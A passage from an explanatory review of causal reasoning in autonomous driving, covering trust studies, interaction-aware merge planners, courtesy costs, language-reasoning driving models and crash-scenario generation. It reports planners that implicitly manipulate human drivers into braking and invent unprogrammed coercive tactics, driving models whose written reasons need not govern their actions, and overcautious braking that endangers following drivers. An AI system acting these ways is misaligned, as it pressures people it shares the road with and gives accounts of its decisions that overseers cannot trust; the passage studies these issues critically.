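| Scooter yields → participant's trust | The researchers |
| Scooter does what the participant wanted → well-being and trust | The researchers chose the action, and participants chose their preference |
| Trust ↔ well-being | Neither, since both were answers to questions |
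| Scooter yields → other road user's well-being | Nobody, since this was assumed |

The researchers controlled what the robot and scooter did, and balanced the order of the scenes so that no scene always came first. They do not say whether they assigned participants to the 32 combinations at random. If they did, the study is good evidence that a yielding robot improves the ratings given by people watching these videos. It is weaker evidence that trust improves well-being, because a cheerful person might rate both highly.

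They chose the network's links by testing for statistical associations and removing those that were not significant, then used cross-validation to choose between candidate structures. Neither step shows that a link is causal. The significance tests also appear to treat a participant's two rides as independent, although the same person's answers are likely to be similar, so some p-values may be too small. The software could still calculate an expected utility for each action, but this would reflect the action's effects only to the extent that the links are causal.

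Liu and colleagues' study of pedestrians and a robotic wheelchair has a similar limit. They report that understanding the situation directly increases trust, but they could not control how well each person understood it, so this finding depends on the assumptions of the discovery method. An effect of the wheelchair's messages would have experimental support, because the researchers varied those messages.

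Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that four encounters per person may not show how trust and well-being develop. Their forecasts cover ten consecutive encounters, well beyond what any participant experienced.

### Testing the effect on a human driver

A structural equation for another driver's stress could be very simple. Let c be 1 if the ego vehicle cuts in and 0 if it waits. With invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 8:

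stress = 2 + 3c + u

If the ego vehicle cuts in and the driver reports 7, then u = 2, perhaps because the driver was already late. If the vehicle had waited, the driver would have reported 4. This counterfactual is no harder to calculate than the follower's braking in the first section, but nobody has measured the effect of cutting in, which is 3 here, for real drivers.

Researchers could use a driving simulator to estimate how an autonomous vehicle's behaviour affects a nearby driver's stress. They should randomly vary whether the vehicle alongside the participant cuts in or waits and, separately, whether it carries a "Self-Driving" label. Comparing all four combinations would show how much stress comes from the manoeuvre, how much comes from the label, and whether the same manoeuvre is more frightening when the vehicle is labelled as self-driving. Researchers should measure participants'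 stress directly rather than assume that one party's feelings mirror another's.

The study would need to be larger than most of the studies above. Researchers would need about 175 people in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between them. The study could use fewer people if everyone experienced every combination, but a first fright may change how people react to the next one.

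Researchers would then have to check the result outside the simulator. *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations* describes the few direct comparisons of physiological reactions as patchy. Researchers could not frighten drivers on a public road, but they could use milder manoeuvres on a closed track. To study lasting distress, they would have to follow people after incidents that happened anyway, without randomisation.

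A well-estimated equation would give the average effect across drivers. That may be enough for choosing the ego vehicle's action, which requires only an estimate of whether cutting in usually causes more stress than waiting. Finding out how much distress an incident caused a particular driver would require asking that driver.

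## How can a vehicle use causal models to choose safer actions?

An autonomous vehicle can use a causal model to predict how another driver would respond to each action it might take, then choose the action with the best predicted result. In small simulated tests, this has helped vehicles merge faster and with fewer crashes. But a planner that assumes other drivers will make way may force them to brake, and it can cause a crash if its model of them is wrong.

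### Planning around a reaction

Planners traditionally predicted where other cars would go and kept out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, treated the other driver's response as an effect of the robot car's own action. Their method solves one optimisation inside another:

u<sub>R</sub>* = the u<sub>R</sub> that maximises R<sub>R</sub>(x, u<sub>R</sub>, u<sub>H</sub>*(x, u<sub>R</sub>))

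u<sub>H</sub>*(x, u<sub>R</sub>) = the u<sub>H</sub> that maximises R<sub>H</sub>(x, u<sub>R</sub>, u<sub>H</sub>)

Here x is the current state of both cars, u<sub>R</sub> and u<sub>H</sub> are the actions of the robot car and the human over the next few seconds, and R<sub>R</sub> and R<sub>H</sub> are their rewards. For each plan, the software computes the driver's best response, then selects the plan that gives the robot car the highest reward given that response. The second line acts as a structural equation for the driver, and each plan is an intervention.

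Suppose an ego vehicle can merge ahead of another driver or behind them, with these invented rewards:

| Ego vehicle's action | Other driver brakes | Other driver keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | Ego 10, driver 6 | Crash: ego −100, driver −100 |
| Merge behind | Ego 5, driver 8 | Ego 7, driver 10 |

If the ego vehicle merges ahead, the driver's best response is to brake, which gives the ego vehicle a reward of 10. If it merges behind, the driver keeps their speed and the ego vehicle gets a reward of 7, so it merges ahead. A planner that treats the other car as a moving obstacle would assume that the car keeps its speed in both cases, and would merge behind to avoid a crash.

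The method also produced tactics that nobody had programmed. The robot car blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and Sadigh and colleagues describe it backing up slightly at a junction to get a driver to go first. Their user study suggested that such plans can change how real people drive.

*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that this kind of optimisation "can implicitly manipulate" the human driver. To keep the calculation manageable, each car considers its influence on only one driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed. The planner therefore won't predict a collision in which that driver brakes and a tailgater runs into them.

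### When the driver does not brake

In the table, merging ahead is a good choice only if the driver almost always brakes. If the driver fails to brake with probability p, the expected reward is 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. This is higher than the 7 for merging behind only when p is below 2.7%. If one driver in 20 is looking at a phone and fails to brake, the expected reward falls to 4.5.

Sadigh and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that drivers are "noisily optimal", meaning that the probability of a response is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. With the rewards in the table, the chance of not braking is about 1 in 10<sup>46</sup>. The exact figure depends on these invented rewards, but the formula makes the worst mistakes the least likely whatever the rewards, even though a driver who has not seen the ego vehicle does not know how bad a mistake would be.

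The driver's reaction time also matters. Suppose the ego vehicle merges at 25 m/s in front of a driver doing 30 m/s, and accelerates at 1 m/s². If the driver immediately brakes at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by 4.2 metres before the speeds match, so a planner might accept a gap of 4.5 metres. But if the driver takes a second to react, the 4.5-metre gap has closed by the time they start to brake, and the cars collide.

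Mustafa and colleagues tested this danger in a simulated merge from a slip road. Their planner samples many possible plans and several reactions to each, then estimates the chance of a collision. It can also edge forward to find out whether a driver will yield before committing itself. They compared it with four simpler planners that used the same prediction model:

| How the planner predicts other drivers | Runs with a collision | Time to merge |
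|---|---|---|
| Several reactions to each plan | 0% | 8.3 s |
| Several reactions, with fixed probabilities | 15% | 9.1 s |
| Only the likeliest reaction to each plan | 20% | 7.5 s |
| Reactions to its previous plan only | 25% | 7.8 s |
| No reaction to its plan | 10% | 11.5 s |

The three planners that accounted for other drivers' reactions more crudely crashed more often than the one that ignored those reactions. Mustafa and colleagues attribute this to the planners overestimating the chance that the approaching driver would yield. The result is suggestive, but each planner had only 20 runs, and a planner with a true collision rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a collision. The other drivers were simulated, with a built-in level of cooperativeness. In a second scenario, the full planner completed 75% of its merges and the planner that ignored reactions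 completed 37.5%, although these percentages fit 16 runs better than the stated 20.

INTERACT, the planner from Distelzweig and colleagues, predicts reactions to five broad intentions, such as an early or a late lane change, and then refines the path for each one. In 30 simulated lane-change scenes, it scored 89.07 out of 100. When the researchers replaced its predictions with ones that did not depend on its plan, the score fell by 4.36 points because the vehicle made less progress. Neither version caused a collision, so this test shows a gain in efficiency but not in safety. On a wider set of hard scenes, the same replacement made almost no difference.

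A high score in closed-loop tests like these does not guarantee that a planner takes other drivers into account. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* cites studies in which models scored well while largely ignoring other vehicles, because most of the recorded scenes showed uneventful driving straight ahead.

INTERACT also penalises paths that stray too far from the one used to predict the reaction. Without this penalty, the vehicle made more progress on the hard scenes, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points. The planner had found paths that looked good only because it judged them using predicted reactions that no longer applied.

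### Limiting what the vehicle imposes

A designer can make a planner count the cost to the other driver. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add a courtesy term:

total cost = own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the alternative)

The weight λ sets how much the effect on the other driver counts in the ego vehicle's decision. In the merge table, merging ahead reduces the other driver's reward from 10 to 6, so the ego vehicle's adjusted reward is 10 − 4λ. The ego vehicle merges behind when λ is above 0.75.

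In Sun and colleagues' simulations, raising λ made the robot car leave a larger gap, until the human no longer had to brake. When the human was driving slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind them.

As with harm, the result depends on which alternative the robot car's action is compared with. Sun and colleagues consider three: the robot car is absent, it does whatever suits the driver best, or it carries on as before. Suppose a driver wants to turn right into the path of a robot car coming from the left. If the alternative is that the robot car carries on as before, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the robot car can go first without a penalty. With either of the other alternatives, the robot car slows down to let the driver turn.

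Subtracting the alternative also keeps the planner from counting braking that the ego vehicle did not cause. If a driver would have braked at 1 m/s² for a queue and a merge makes them brake at 3 m/s², the merge causes only 2 m/s² of that braking. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) instead scores courtesy by how little the ego vehicle's presence changes the other driver's probable behaviour. If that presence raises the chance of braking from 10% to 80%, the score falls from 1 to 0.32. This measure also penalises changes that the driver would welcome, such as being able to join a busy road because the ego vehicle held back traffic.

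None of these penalties protects against a wrong driver model, because the planner uses that model to calculate them. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, the robot car's planner used the human's exact cost function. A more robust rule would be to merge only where the other driver does not need to brake. In the example with speeds of 25 and 30 m/s, the gap must exceed 12.5 metres because the ego vehicle needs five seconds to reach the other car's speed. In dense traffic such a gap may never appear, so the rule would bring back the excessive caution that interaction-aware planning was meant to prevent.

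Regulators face the same trade-off. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The draft included a requirement about unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal to clarify that normal interactions, such as joining from a slip road, do not break this requirement even though other drivers must adjust their speed. The summary's examples give no figure for how hard those drivers may have to brake.

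### Planning with a hidden cause

Cannizzaro and Kunze designed a planner called CAR-DESPOT for situations in which an unobserved confounder affects what a robot experiences. It builds on an existing planner that assigns probabilities to hidden states and searches a sample of possible futures. CAR-DESPOT adds a causal model so that it can evaluate each action as an intervention. It outperformed the original planner in the grid world with magnetic interference described in the first section.

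The merge example shows why this matters in traffic. Suppose the other driver eases off. As calculated earlier, 16% of such drivers would fail to slow if the ego vehicle merged, but a model trained on human merges predicts 2%. Using the rewards in the table above, and treating a failure to slow as a crash:

- with the wrong figure, merging ahead scores 10 − 110 × 0.02 = 7.8, so the ego vehicle merges ahead;
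- with the right figure, it scores 10 − 110 × 0.16 = −7.6, so the ego vehicle merges behind.

A causal planner avoids this mistake because it raises its estimate of the driver's willingness from 50% to 80% when the driver eases off, but not when the ego vehicle decides to merge. A second independent sign of the same strength would reduce the risk to 4.7%, and a third would reduce it to 1.2%, which is low enough to merge ahead.

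Cannizzaro and Kunze could fit part of their causal model to data from the true model of the grid world, but nobody has a true model of drivers' willingness.

### Which road users matter?

A planner can save time by predicting reactions only for the road users who matter. Deleting each road user in turn to find out which ones matter can give the wrong answer. In the earlier example of two cars that each block a left turn, deleting either car leaves the turn blocked, so neither seems to matter. This is overdetermination, because either car alone is enough to block the turn. Lusvarghi and colleagues call it confounding, but neither car is a common cause of anything.

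Their alternative adds each road user to an empty road and scores its relevance as the average distance by which this shifts the ego vehicle's five-second plan. In one example, a car turning across the ego vehicle's path forced it to slow down and scored 6.1 metres. Another car, which stopped to give way, scored zero.

Adding and deleting have opposite blind spots, as the earlier example of overtaking a lorry also shows:

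| Scene | Deleting one at a time | Adding one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars each block a left turn | Neither matters | Both matter |
| A lorry is ahead and a car alongside prevents overtaking | Both matter | Only the lorry matters |
| A lorry is ahead and either of two cars alongside would prevent overtaking | Only the lorry matters | Only the lorry matters |

Both tests miss the two cars in the last row. Checking every combination of road users would find them, but 30 road users have more than a billion combinations.

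Lusvarghi and colleagues used 10,000 simulated scenes to train a model that estimates each road user's relevance in 0.9 milliseconds, so 30 road users would take about 27 milliseconds. Its typical error was 0.5 metres. All the scenes came from a single junction without traffic lights.

Lusvarghi and colleagues scored the car that stopped to give way as zero, which they regard as more accurate than the labels in an earlier dataset, where human annotators had marked such a car as relevant. But the simulator supplied the planner with the car's future path, including the stop. On a real road, the ego vehicle would have only a forecast, so it should keep monitoring a driver who might fail to stop.

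### How people negotiate a merge

Interaction-aware planners usually assume that the autonomous vehicle acts and the human responds. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) argue in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* that drivers in real merges influence each other through their speed and position.

In this model, each driver has a plan and a belief about where the other car will be, based on how it is moving. A driver changes the plan when the perceived risk of a collision rises above a personal threshold, and returns to normal driving once that risk has stayed low for long enough. The model does not assume that people choose the best response.

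The researchers compared it with 990 simulated merges by nine pairs of people, who could accelerate and brake but not steer. It reproduced three aspects of their behaviour:

- **Control.** Drivers held a steady acceleration and changed it at distinct moments. In some pairs, one person made nearly all the adjustments.
- **Gaps.** The average gap was 4.8 metres in the model and 4.5 metres between people, although the model predicted the gaps of particular pairs less well.
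- **Order.** A driver who was on course to arrive further ahead was more likely to merge first.

The model also had nearly the same number of collisions as the people (29 against 28). But the researchers had fitted each driver's thresholds to data from the same experiment, so these results do not show how well the model would predict a new driver. The experiment had no right of way and no autonomous vehicles.

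A planner like Sadigh and colleagues' predicts that a driver will brake as soon as braking is the best response, which may be dangerous if the driver has a high threshold. Such a driver may do nothing until the risk feels serious, especially if other people have usually adjusted instead.

### Do drivers exploit cautious vehicles?

Some people say they would take advantage of an autonomous vehicle's caution, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Ma and Zhang showed drivers videos of four traffic situations, paused each one before the other vehicle's next move was visible, and asked the drivers what they would do. In one situation, they could turn left across the path of an oncoming vehicle or wait for it to pass. Aggressive drivers were more likely to choose the risky option when the other vehicle was autonomous than when a human was driving it, while defensive drivers' choices did not differ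 significantly between the two.

In a simulator study by Unni and colleagues, participants could earn a bonus for finishing on time. Seven of the 12 whose data they analysed said they preferred to turn in front of the supposedly cautious autonomous cars. Yet the gap that people accepted half the time was almost the same for autonomous cars (3.09 seconds) and human-driven ones (3.08 seconds). Choices were more consistent in front of autonomous cars, although the study included few gaps between three and six seconds.

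Unni and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which people under time pressure accepted more gaps in front of autonomous vehicles. They also cite work on pedestrians as evidence that people exploit such vehicles, but Ma and Zhang describe what appears to be the same work as a game-theoretic model, which would make the finding a prediction rather than an observation.

Crash reports are also hard to interpret. Ma and Zhang cite a comparison in which rear-end collisions made up 64.2% of crashes between human-driven and automated vehicles, against 28.3% of those between human-driven vehicles. Drivers may misjudge how automated vehicles brake, but the share would also be higher if automated vehicles had fewer crashes of other kinds.

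### When drivers learn from the vehicle

Even a correct causal model can become outdated if drivers adapt. Suppose engineers test merges at random moments and correctly find that 60% of drivers slow down, as in the earlier example. They then programme the ego vehicle to back off whenever a driver does not slow. Regular commuters learn that they lose nothing by keeping their speed, and half the willing drivers stop yielding. The share who slow falls to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 40%.

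The ego vehicle's behaviour changed the equation that describes how drivers respond to it, even though the engineers had not left out a confounder or drawn an arrow the wrong way. Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique. People adjust to a new policy, so relationships estimated under the old one may no longer hold.

Software updates could make the problem worse. Drivers who have learned that a vehicle always brakes for them may keep turning across its path after an update makes it more assertive. If the new planner predicts that those drivers will brake while they expect the vehicle to brake, both may fail to brake in time.

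Engineers could include drivers' expectations of the vehicle as a variable, but those expectations could change after a news story as well as after a software update, because Unni and colleagues' participants acted on what they had been told even though both kinds of car drove identically. A more practical precaution is to compare predicted reactions with real ones continuously. When they start to diverge, the vehicle can stop relying on other drivers to brake and instead wait for a gap like the 12.5-metre one, which is large enough if the other driver keeps the same speed.

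## Do driving models that reason in language reason causally?

Some driving models now plan a path and write a reason for each manoeuvre, such as slowing for a pedestrian. Several drive better in tests after training on causal or counterfactual explanations. However, the few direct tests provide little evidence that the written reasons control the driving, or that the models can identify what causes an accident.

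### From camera images to a reason and a path

These vision-language-action models take camera images and text as input and produce text and a planned path. A prominent example is NVIDIA's Alpamayo line. The latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, combines a 32-billion-parameter "reasoner" with a 2-billion-parameter "action expert" and accepts video from up to seven cameras. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, its planned path consists of 64 waypoints, and the company released the model's weights in August 2026.

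*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains how the Alpamayo design works:

1. The language model reads the images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt.
2. It writes a "chain of causation", a short text that links a driving decision to its causes.
3. The action expert starts with random noise and refines it into a path. As it does so, it can draw on everything the language model has stored about the images, the motion, the prompt and the chain of causation.

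In the third step, the scene can affect the path both through the written reason and directly through the images. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the reasoning as "correctly reflected in the trajectory generation afterwards". But writing the reason first does not guarantee that the action expert uses it.

The basic training does not guarantee it either. The language model learns to reproduce a reference explanation. For the action expert, a program mixes a recorded action a with random noise ε:

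z = (1 − t)ε + t·a

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded action), and the network learns to output a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. If the images contain enough information to do this, the network can do it without using the text.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduced the chain-of-causation data, adds a later training stage that, according to Chembu and colleagues, rewards good reasoning, safe and accurate paths, and consistency between the two. Rewarding reasoning alone had made the paths less accurate. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) also found a tension between reasoning quality and driving performance when training a leading model with rewards. A consistency reward makes the text and the path agree, but they could agree only because both depend on the same images, which would make the images a confounder.

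### What would show that a reason governs the action?

Suppose an ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s towards a crossing where a pedestrian is stepping out. The model writes that it is slowing for the pedestrian. Researchers could remove the pedestrian from the images, let the model write a new reason, and then try every combination of old and new images and text. The speeds here are invented:

| Images | Written reason | Planned speed after 3 seconds |
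|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Slowing for a pedestrian | 5 m/s |
| No pedestrian | The road is clear | 15 m/s |
| Pedestrian | The road is clear | 6 m/s |
| No pedestrian | Slowing for a pedestrian | 14 m/s |

The pedestrian changes the planned speed by 10 m/s, but changing the text alone changes it by only 1 m/s, so most of the pedestrian's effect does not pass through the text. If the last two speeds were 15 and 5 m/s instead, all of the effect would pass through the text.

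In the table, the original reason is still an accurate report, because the pedestrian did cause the car to slow. That may be enough for someone investigating a crash, but not for an engineer who hopes to correct the car's driving by correcting its reasoning.

The model's stated reason must also depend on the relevant parts of the scene. The reason and the planned path should both change when the named cause is removed, and stay the same when something irrelevant is removed. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests driving models both by editing their reasons and by removing the objects those reasons name.

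An ordinary driving score covers only the first row of the table, so it would be the same whichever route the model used. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also warns that a coherent explanation may be a rationalisation with no causal link to the decision.

### Gains from counterfactual training

Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *C-CoT*, trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model to reason in five written stages. The model describes the scene, identifies the most critical road user, judges the current risk, judges the risk of nine alternative actions, and then chooses an action and a path. In each alternative, the vehicle accelerates, holds its speed or slows for one second, then does one of the same three things for the next two seconds. None of the alternatives involves steering.

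The training labels count an action as unsafe if the time to collision falls below three seconds. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 10 m/s. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for one second cuts the time to collision from 6 seconds to 3.4. This action is labelled safe if the ego vehicle then slows at the same rate, because the time stays above three seconds, but unsafe if it holds its new speed, because the time falls to 1.4 seconds.

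This example assumes that the car ahead keeps its speed. Tian and colleagues describe no step in which other drivers react to the alternative action. The question is also an interventional one in Pearl's terms, because it is about what would happen if the car accelerated now. Oh and Lee make the same point about earlier driving research that uses the word "counterfactual".

Tian and colleagues used 2,496 examples from simulated junction scenes, based on American pre-crash reports, and kept about a fifth of them for testing:

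| Version | Risky scenes detected | Planned paths that collide |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompted to use the five stages | 68.7% | 5.03% |
| Trained model, all five stages | 81.9% | 3.52% |
| Trained model, no alternative actions | 78.0% | 3.69% |
| Trained model, no written reasoning | – | 4.72% |

The first two rows differ in whether the model had trained on this kind of scene, so they cannot show what the counterfactual stage adds. The third row is a better comparison, but with about 500 test examples, the difference between 3.69% and 3.52% is roughly one collision. Written reasoning as a whole made a larger difference of about six collisions, which may be a real benefit. But the researchers' description does not rule out that they removed the stages only at test time. If they did, some of the difference could come from asking the model to answer in an unfamiliar format.

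*DriveFoundry* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, also trains on comparisons between possible manoeuvres. In closed-loop simulation, its nine-billion-parameter model beat Alpamayo 1.5 on every reported measure. It had a lower rate of close encounters than Alpamayo 2 Super but made less progress. Greater caution could explain both differences. The model passes much of its reasoning between stages as internal codes rather than sentences. This saves time, but researchers cannot test that reasoning by rewriting a sentence.

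### Recognising generated hazards

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, used counterfactual data to train a model that predicts possible futures without explaining them in words. They gave a video generator an image from a real drive and a description of an incident, and it produced a ten-second clip. People then checked each clip and marked when the incident began. The dataset has 7,445 training clips and 1,511 test clips.

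Training on the generated clips raised the model's AUC from 0.49–0.52 to 0.93–0.96, depending on how far ahead the model looked. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen hazardous clip a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing scores 0.5.

This shows that the model learned to recognise hazards in new clips from the same generator, but not that it would recognise real crashes equally well or could identify what caused them. Part of the training paired real drives with generated incidents, so the model may have learned to detect signs of generated video. Lu and colleagues reduced this risk by training the model to give both clips in a pair the same score until the incident began.

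The test also gives little evidence of how other drivers would respond to the ego vehicle. The generator's prompt specifies the incident, and nobody knows whether the real drivers would have behaved as they do in the clip. Better hazard recognition also didn't change the driving much. In the full system, the generated clips raised the planning score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 90.4 to 90.8.

### CausalDriveBench

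Chembu and colleagues tested causal reasoning more directly with 7,285 questions about recorded urban scenes. In the earlier example of a green light, a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked car, the questions would take forms like these:

- **Active.** The ego vehicle went ahead. Would it have done so if the light had been red?
- **Dormant.** What single change would make the pedestrian affect the ego vehicle?
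- **Distractor.** Would removing the parked car change what the ego vehicle does?

The language model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a causal graph for each scene, and people corrected 46% of the graphs. Most corrections changed an object's causal status, usually from cause to distractor. A later check of 365 questions found three errors, which shows good agreement between annotators, but nobody could rerun the real scenes to confirm the answers.

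The researchers tested ten driving models and three general vision-language models. Guessing would score 45.8%. For 1,000 of the questions that change the circumstances, they also built reference paths and checked whether each model altered its own path appropriately. The table shows seven of the 13 models:

| Model | Questions right | Average path error in the real scene | Paths altered appropriately |
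|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general) | 70.6% | 1.79 m | 14.7% |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 m | 15.0% |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 3.97 m | 10.2% |
| Orion | 57.3% | 8.10 m | 0% |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 20.1% |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 48.7% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 16.8% |

(The figure for Cosmos-Reason-2 in the last column comes from a different grading scale.)

UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but ranked seventh at answering the questions. Across all 13 models, the correlation between path error and correct answers was −0.1. Chembu and colleagues conclude that planning and question answering are independent abilities, but 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

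Four models scored below chance, which random mistakes would not normally produce. Alpamayo 1.5 correctly answered 16.7% of one set of yes-or-no questions about distractors. It may have tended to answer "yes", or the scoring software may have failed to read its answers and counted them as wrong. Orion scored zero on every multiple-choice question, which the researchers attribute to its answer format. Some of these scores therefore understate what the models can do.

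Training for driving appears to weaken causal question-answering. OpenREAD scored 2.3 percentage points below the general model it came from, while Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 points below its own. Chembu and colleagues suspect that Alpamayo's consistency reward caused its drop, because it ties explanations to typical driving, whereas OpenREAD's training rewarded correct answers separately from the path. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of three models that differ in other ways, and the researchers did not retrain any of them with a different reward.

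The altered paths are hard to interpret as evidence about reasoning. For example, the light might be red in the question but still green in the camera images. In traffic, a car should rely on its cameras over a false sentence, so a model that keeps its path may have either failed to account for the hypothetical change or correctly given priority to the images.

The benchmark also leaves out the effects that matter most to other drivers, because its graphs have arrows from other road users to the ego vehicle and to each other, but none from the ego vehicle to them. A model could therefore answer every question correctly without being able to tell whether cutting in would make the driver behind brake.

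### Replacing the written reason

Chembu and colleagues also replaced the written reasons in a scene where the ego vehicle accelerates through a green light. The five replacements called for caution near a pedestrian, an emergency stop, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo 1.5 planned almost the same path each time. OpenREAD's path changed with the written reasons only when the researchers also hid the camera images.

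In this scene, the text did not steer Alpamayo 1.5's path. A false reason that contradicts the cameras is a harsh test, as the altered paths were. But the path still did not respond to the reason when the researchers hid both the images and the car's recent motion, which left the text as the main guide to what to do. Removing the reason while keeping the other inputs also made no visible difference.

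However, this was only one easy scene. The written reason might matter more at a confusing junction, where the images leave several reasonable choices. Chembu and colleagues tested the ten-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5, not its larger successor.

### Hiding the cause of an accident

In Oh and Lee's masking experiment, described earlier, people mostly changed their decisions only when the cause of an accident disappeared from the video, but most models did not make this distinction. The experiment also tested whether counterfactual training helps. The researchers trained two versions of each model to choose between stopping, slowing and keeping speed. One version first wrote a question and answer about how events might have gone differently. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with three billion parameters:

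| Measure | Without counterfactual reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped when stopping was right | 21.7% | 45.7% |
| Kept speed when that was right | 59.3% | 45.1% |
| Stopped or slowed in videos of normal driving | 25% | 69% |
| Changed decision when the cause was hidden | 45.7% | 52.4% |
| Changed decision when an irrelevant object was hidden | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Changed decision when background was hidden | 45.8% | 51.9% |

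Counterfactual training more than doubled the rate of correct stops, but the model also braked far more often when nothing was wrong and became no better at singling out the cause. Part of the 46% may be randomness in the model's answers, which researchers could measure by running each unaltered video twice. A few models responded slightly more to the cause than to irrelevant objects. One two-billion-parameter model changed its decision in 45.1% of cases when the cause was hidden and in 40.4% when an irrelevant object was hidden.

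Added text did change these models' decisions, unlike Alpamayo 1.5's decision in the green-light scene. When the researchers inserted text into videos of normal driving, the model with counterfactual training stopped or slowed in 72% of cases after a hazard warning and in 79% after a neutral sentence. A written reason can therefore influence an action without making it appropriate to the scene.

Greater caution can also improve a driving score. Oh and Lee trained models on an existing counterfactual dataset and looked at recorded drives in which the car moved sideways by at least 0.3 metres. The model without counterfactual training planned such a move in 17.9% of these drives, compared with 6.0% for the model with it. Most drives in the dataset go straight ahead, so a model that rarely turns or changes lanes can still have a low average error. This may explain some of the gains other researchers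 attribute to better reasoning.

Such caution can harm other drivers, because a car that brakes for no reason forces the driver behind to react and may frighten them or cause a collision. To test whether a model takes other drivers into account, researchers could start with a simulated scene in which it declines to cut in and writes that the driver behind would have to brake. They could then rerun the scene with that driver 50 metres further back. If the stated reason is the real one, the model should now change lanes, while removing a parked car instead should not change its decision.

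## What do tests in simulation and on public roads show?

On city streets, Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Simulations of a set of real fatal crashes also suggest that Waymo's software would have avoided most of them. Neither result shows that causal models made the cars safer, because neither compares the same car with and without a causal model.

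Researchers use three kinds of test, and each answers a different causal question:

| Test | What the researchers change | Causal question |
|---|---|---|
| Altered scene | One driver's behaviour in a recorded scene | Would there have been a crash if that driver had not given way? |
| Crash reconstruction | Who drives one of the vehicles in a real crash | Would the crash have happened with the autonomous vehicle in that driver's place? |
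| Fleet comparison | Nothing | How many crashes would human drivers have had over the same miles? |

### Making a safe scene dangerous

Dangerous encounters are rare in recorded traffic, so engineers create them by altering uneventful scenes. In *CounterScene*, Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026) look for the road user whose behaviour keeps a scene safe. In one scene, a car on a side road waits for the ego vehicle to pass, and the method generates a version in which the car does not wait.

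To choose the car, the software finds where the ego vehicle's recorded path comes closest to each other road user's path and calculates a score:

crossing paths: relative speed ÷ (difference in arrival times + 0.5)

same direction: relative speed ÷ (distance between the paths + 1)

If the car on the side road reaches the crossing point two seconds after the ego vehicle, with a relative speed of 15 m/s, it scores 15 / 2.5 = 6. The method ranks a crossing conflict above any following conflict, even one with a higher score, if the arrival times at the crossing point differ by less than five seconds and the crossing conflict scores at least 0.05.

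Jing and colleagues call this rule about speed and timing causal selection, but the software does not change each driver's behaviour in turn to see whether a crash follows, as a but-for test would. The published rule also treats any two directions more than about 37 degrees apart as crossing and sets no maximum distance between such paths, so an oncoming car that stays in its own lane could qualify.

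A diffusion model, which turns random noise into paths for everyone in the scene, then generates the dangerous version. As it does so, the software pulls the chosen car towards the crossing point and shrinks the gap between the two arrival times:

new gap = original gap × (1 − p)

Here p measures progress from 0 to 1, and the gap starts to shrink at 0.5. A two-second gap becomes one second at the halfway point, half a second at three quarters and zero at the end. A penalty on jerky movement keeps the path physically plausible. The software directly alters only the chosen car, and the model simulates how other road users respond, based on what it has learned about traffic.

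The table shows the results in 100 nuScenes scenes, averaged over simulations of 8 to 10 seconds. For every method, the researchers generated 16 versions of each scene and kept the most dangerous one.

| Method | Average distance from the recorded paths | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| CounterScene | 1.88 m | 22.7% |
| CCDiff | 2.09 m | 12.3% |
| CTG | 2.48 m | 2.0% |
| STRIVE | 2.72 m | 15.3% |
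| CTG++ | 2.96 m | 3.7% |
| VAE | 3.09 m | 13.3% |

CounterScene produced the most collisions while staying closest to the recordings. On scenes from another dataset, nuPlan, CounterScene and CCDiff both had a collision rate of 40.2% after seven seconds, but CounterScene stayed closer to the recorded paths (2.02 metres against CCDiff's 2.53).

The choice of car had little effect on the collision rate. When the researchers kept everything else the same and chose a car at random, 10% of scenes ended in a collision, compared with 11% under their rule, a difference of about one scene. Their rule did reduce the average distance from the recorded paths from 1.02 to 0.72 metres, presumably because a car already heading for a conflict needs less adjustment. Timing had a larger effect on collisions. Without the shrinking arrival gap, the rate fell from 11% to 7.5%.

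Jing and colleagues also treat frequent hard braking as a sign of realistic near misses. However, their printed formula multiplies the size of a car's acceleration by the cosine of the car's heading, so whether a car counts as braking depends on which way it faces. I would give their hard-braking figures no weight.

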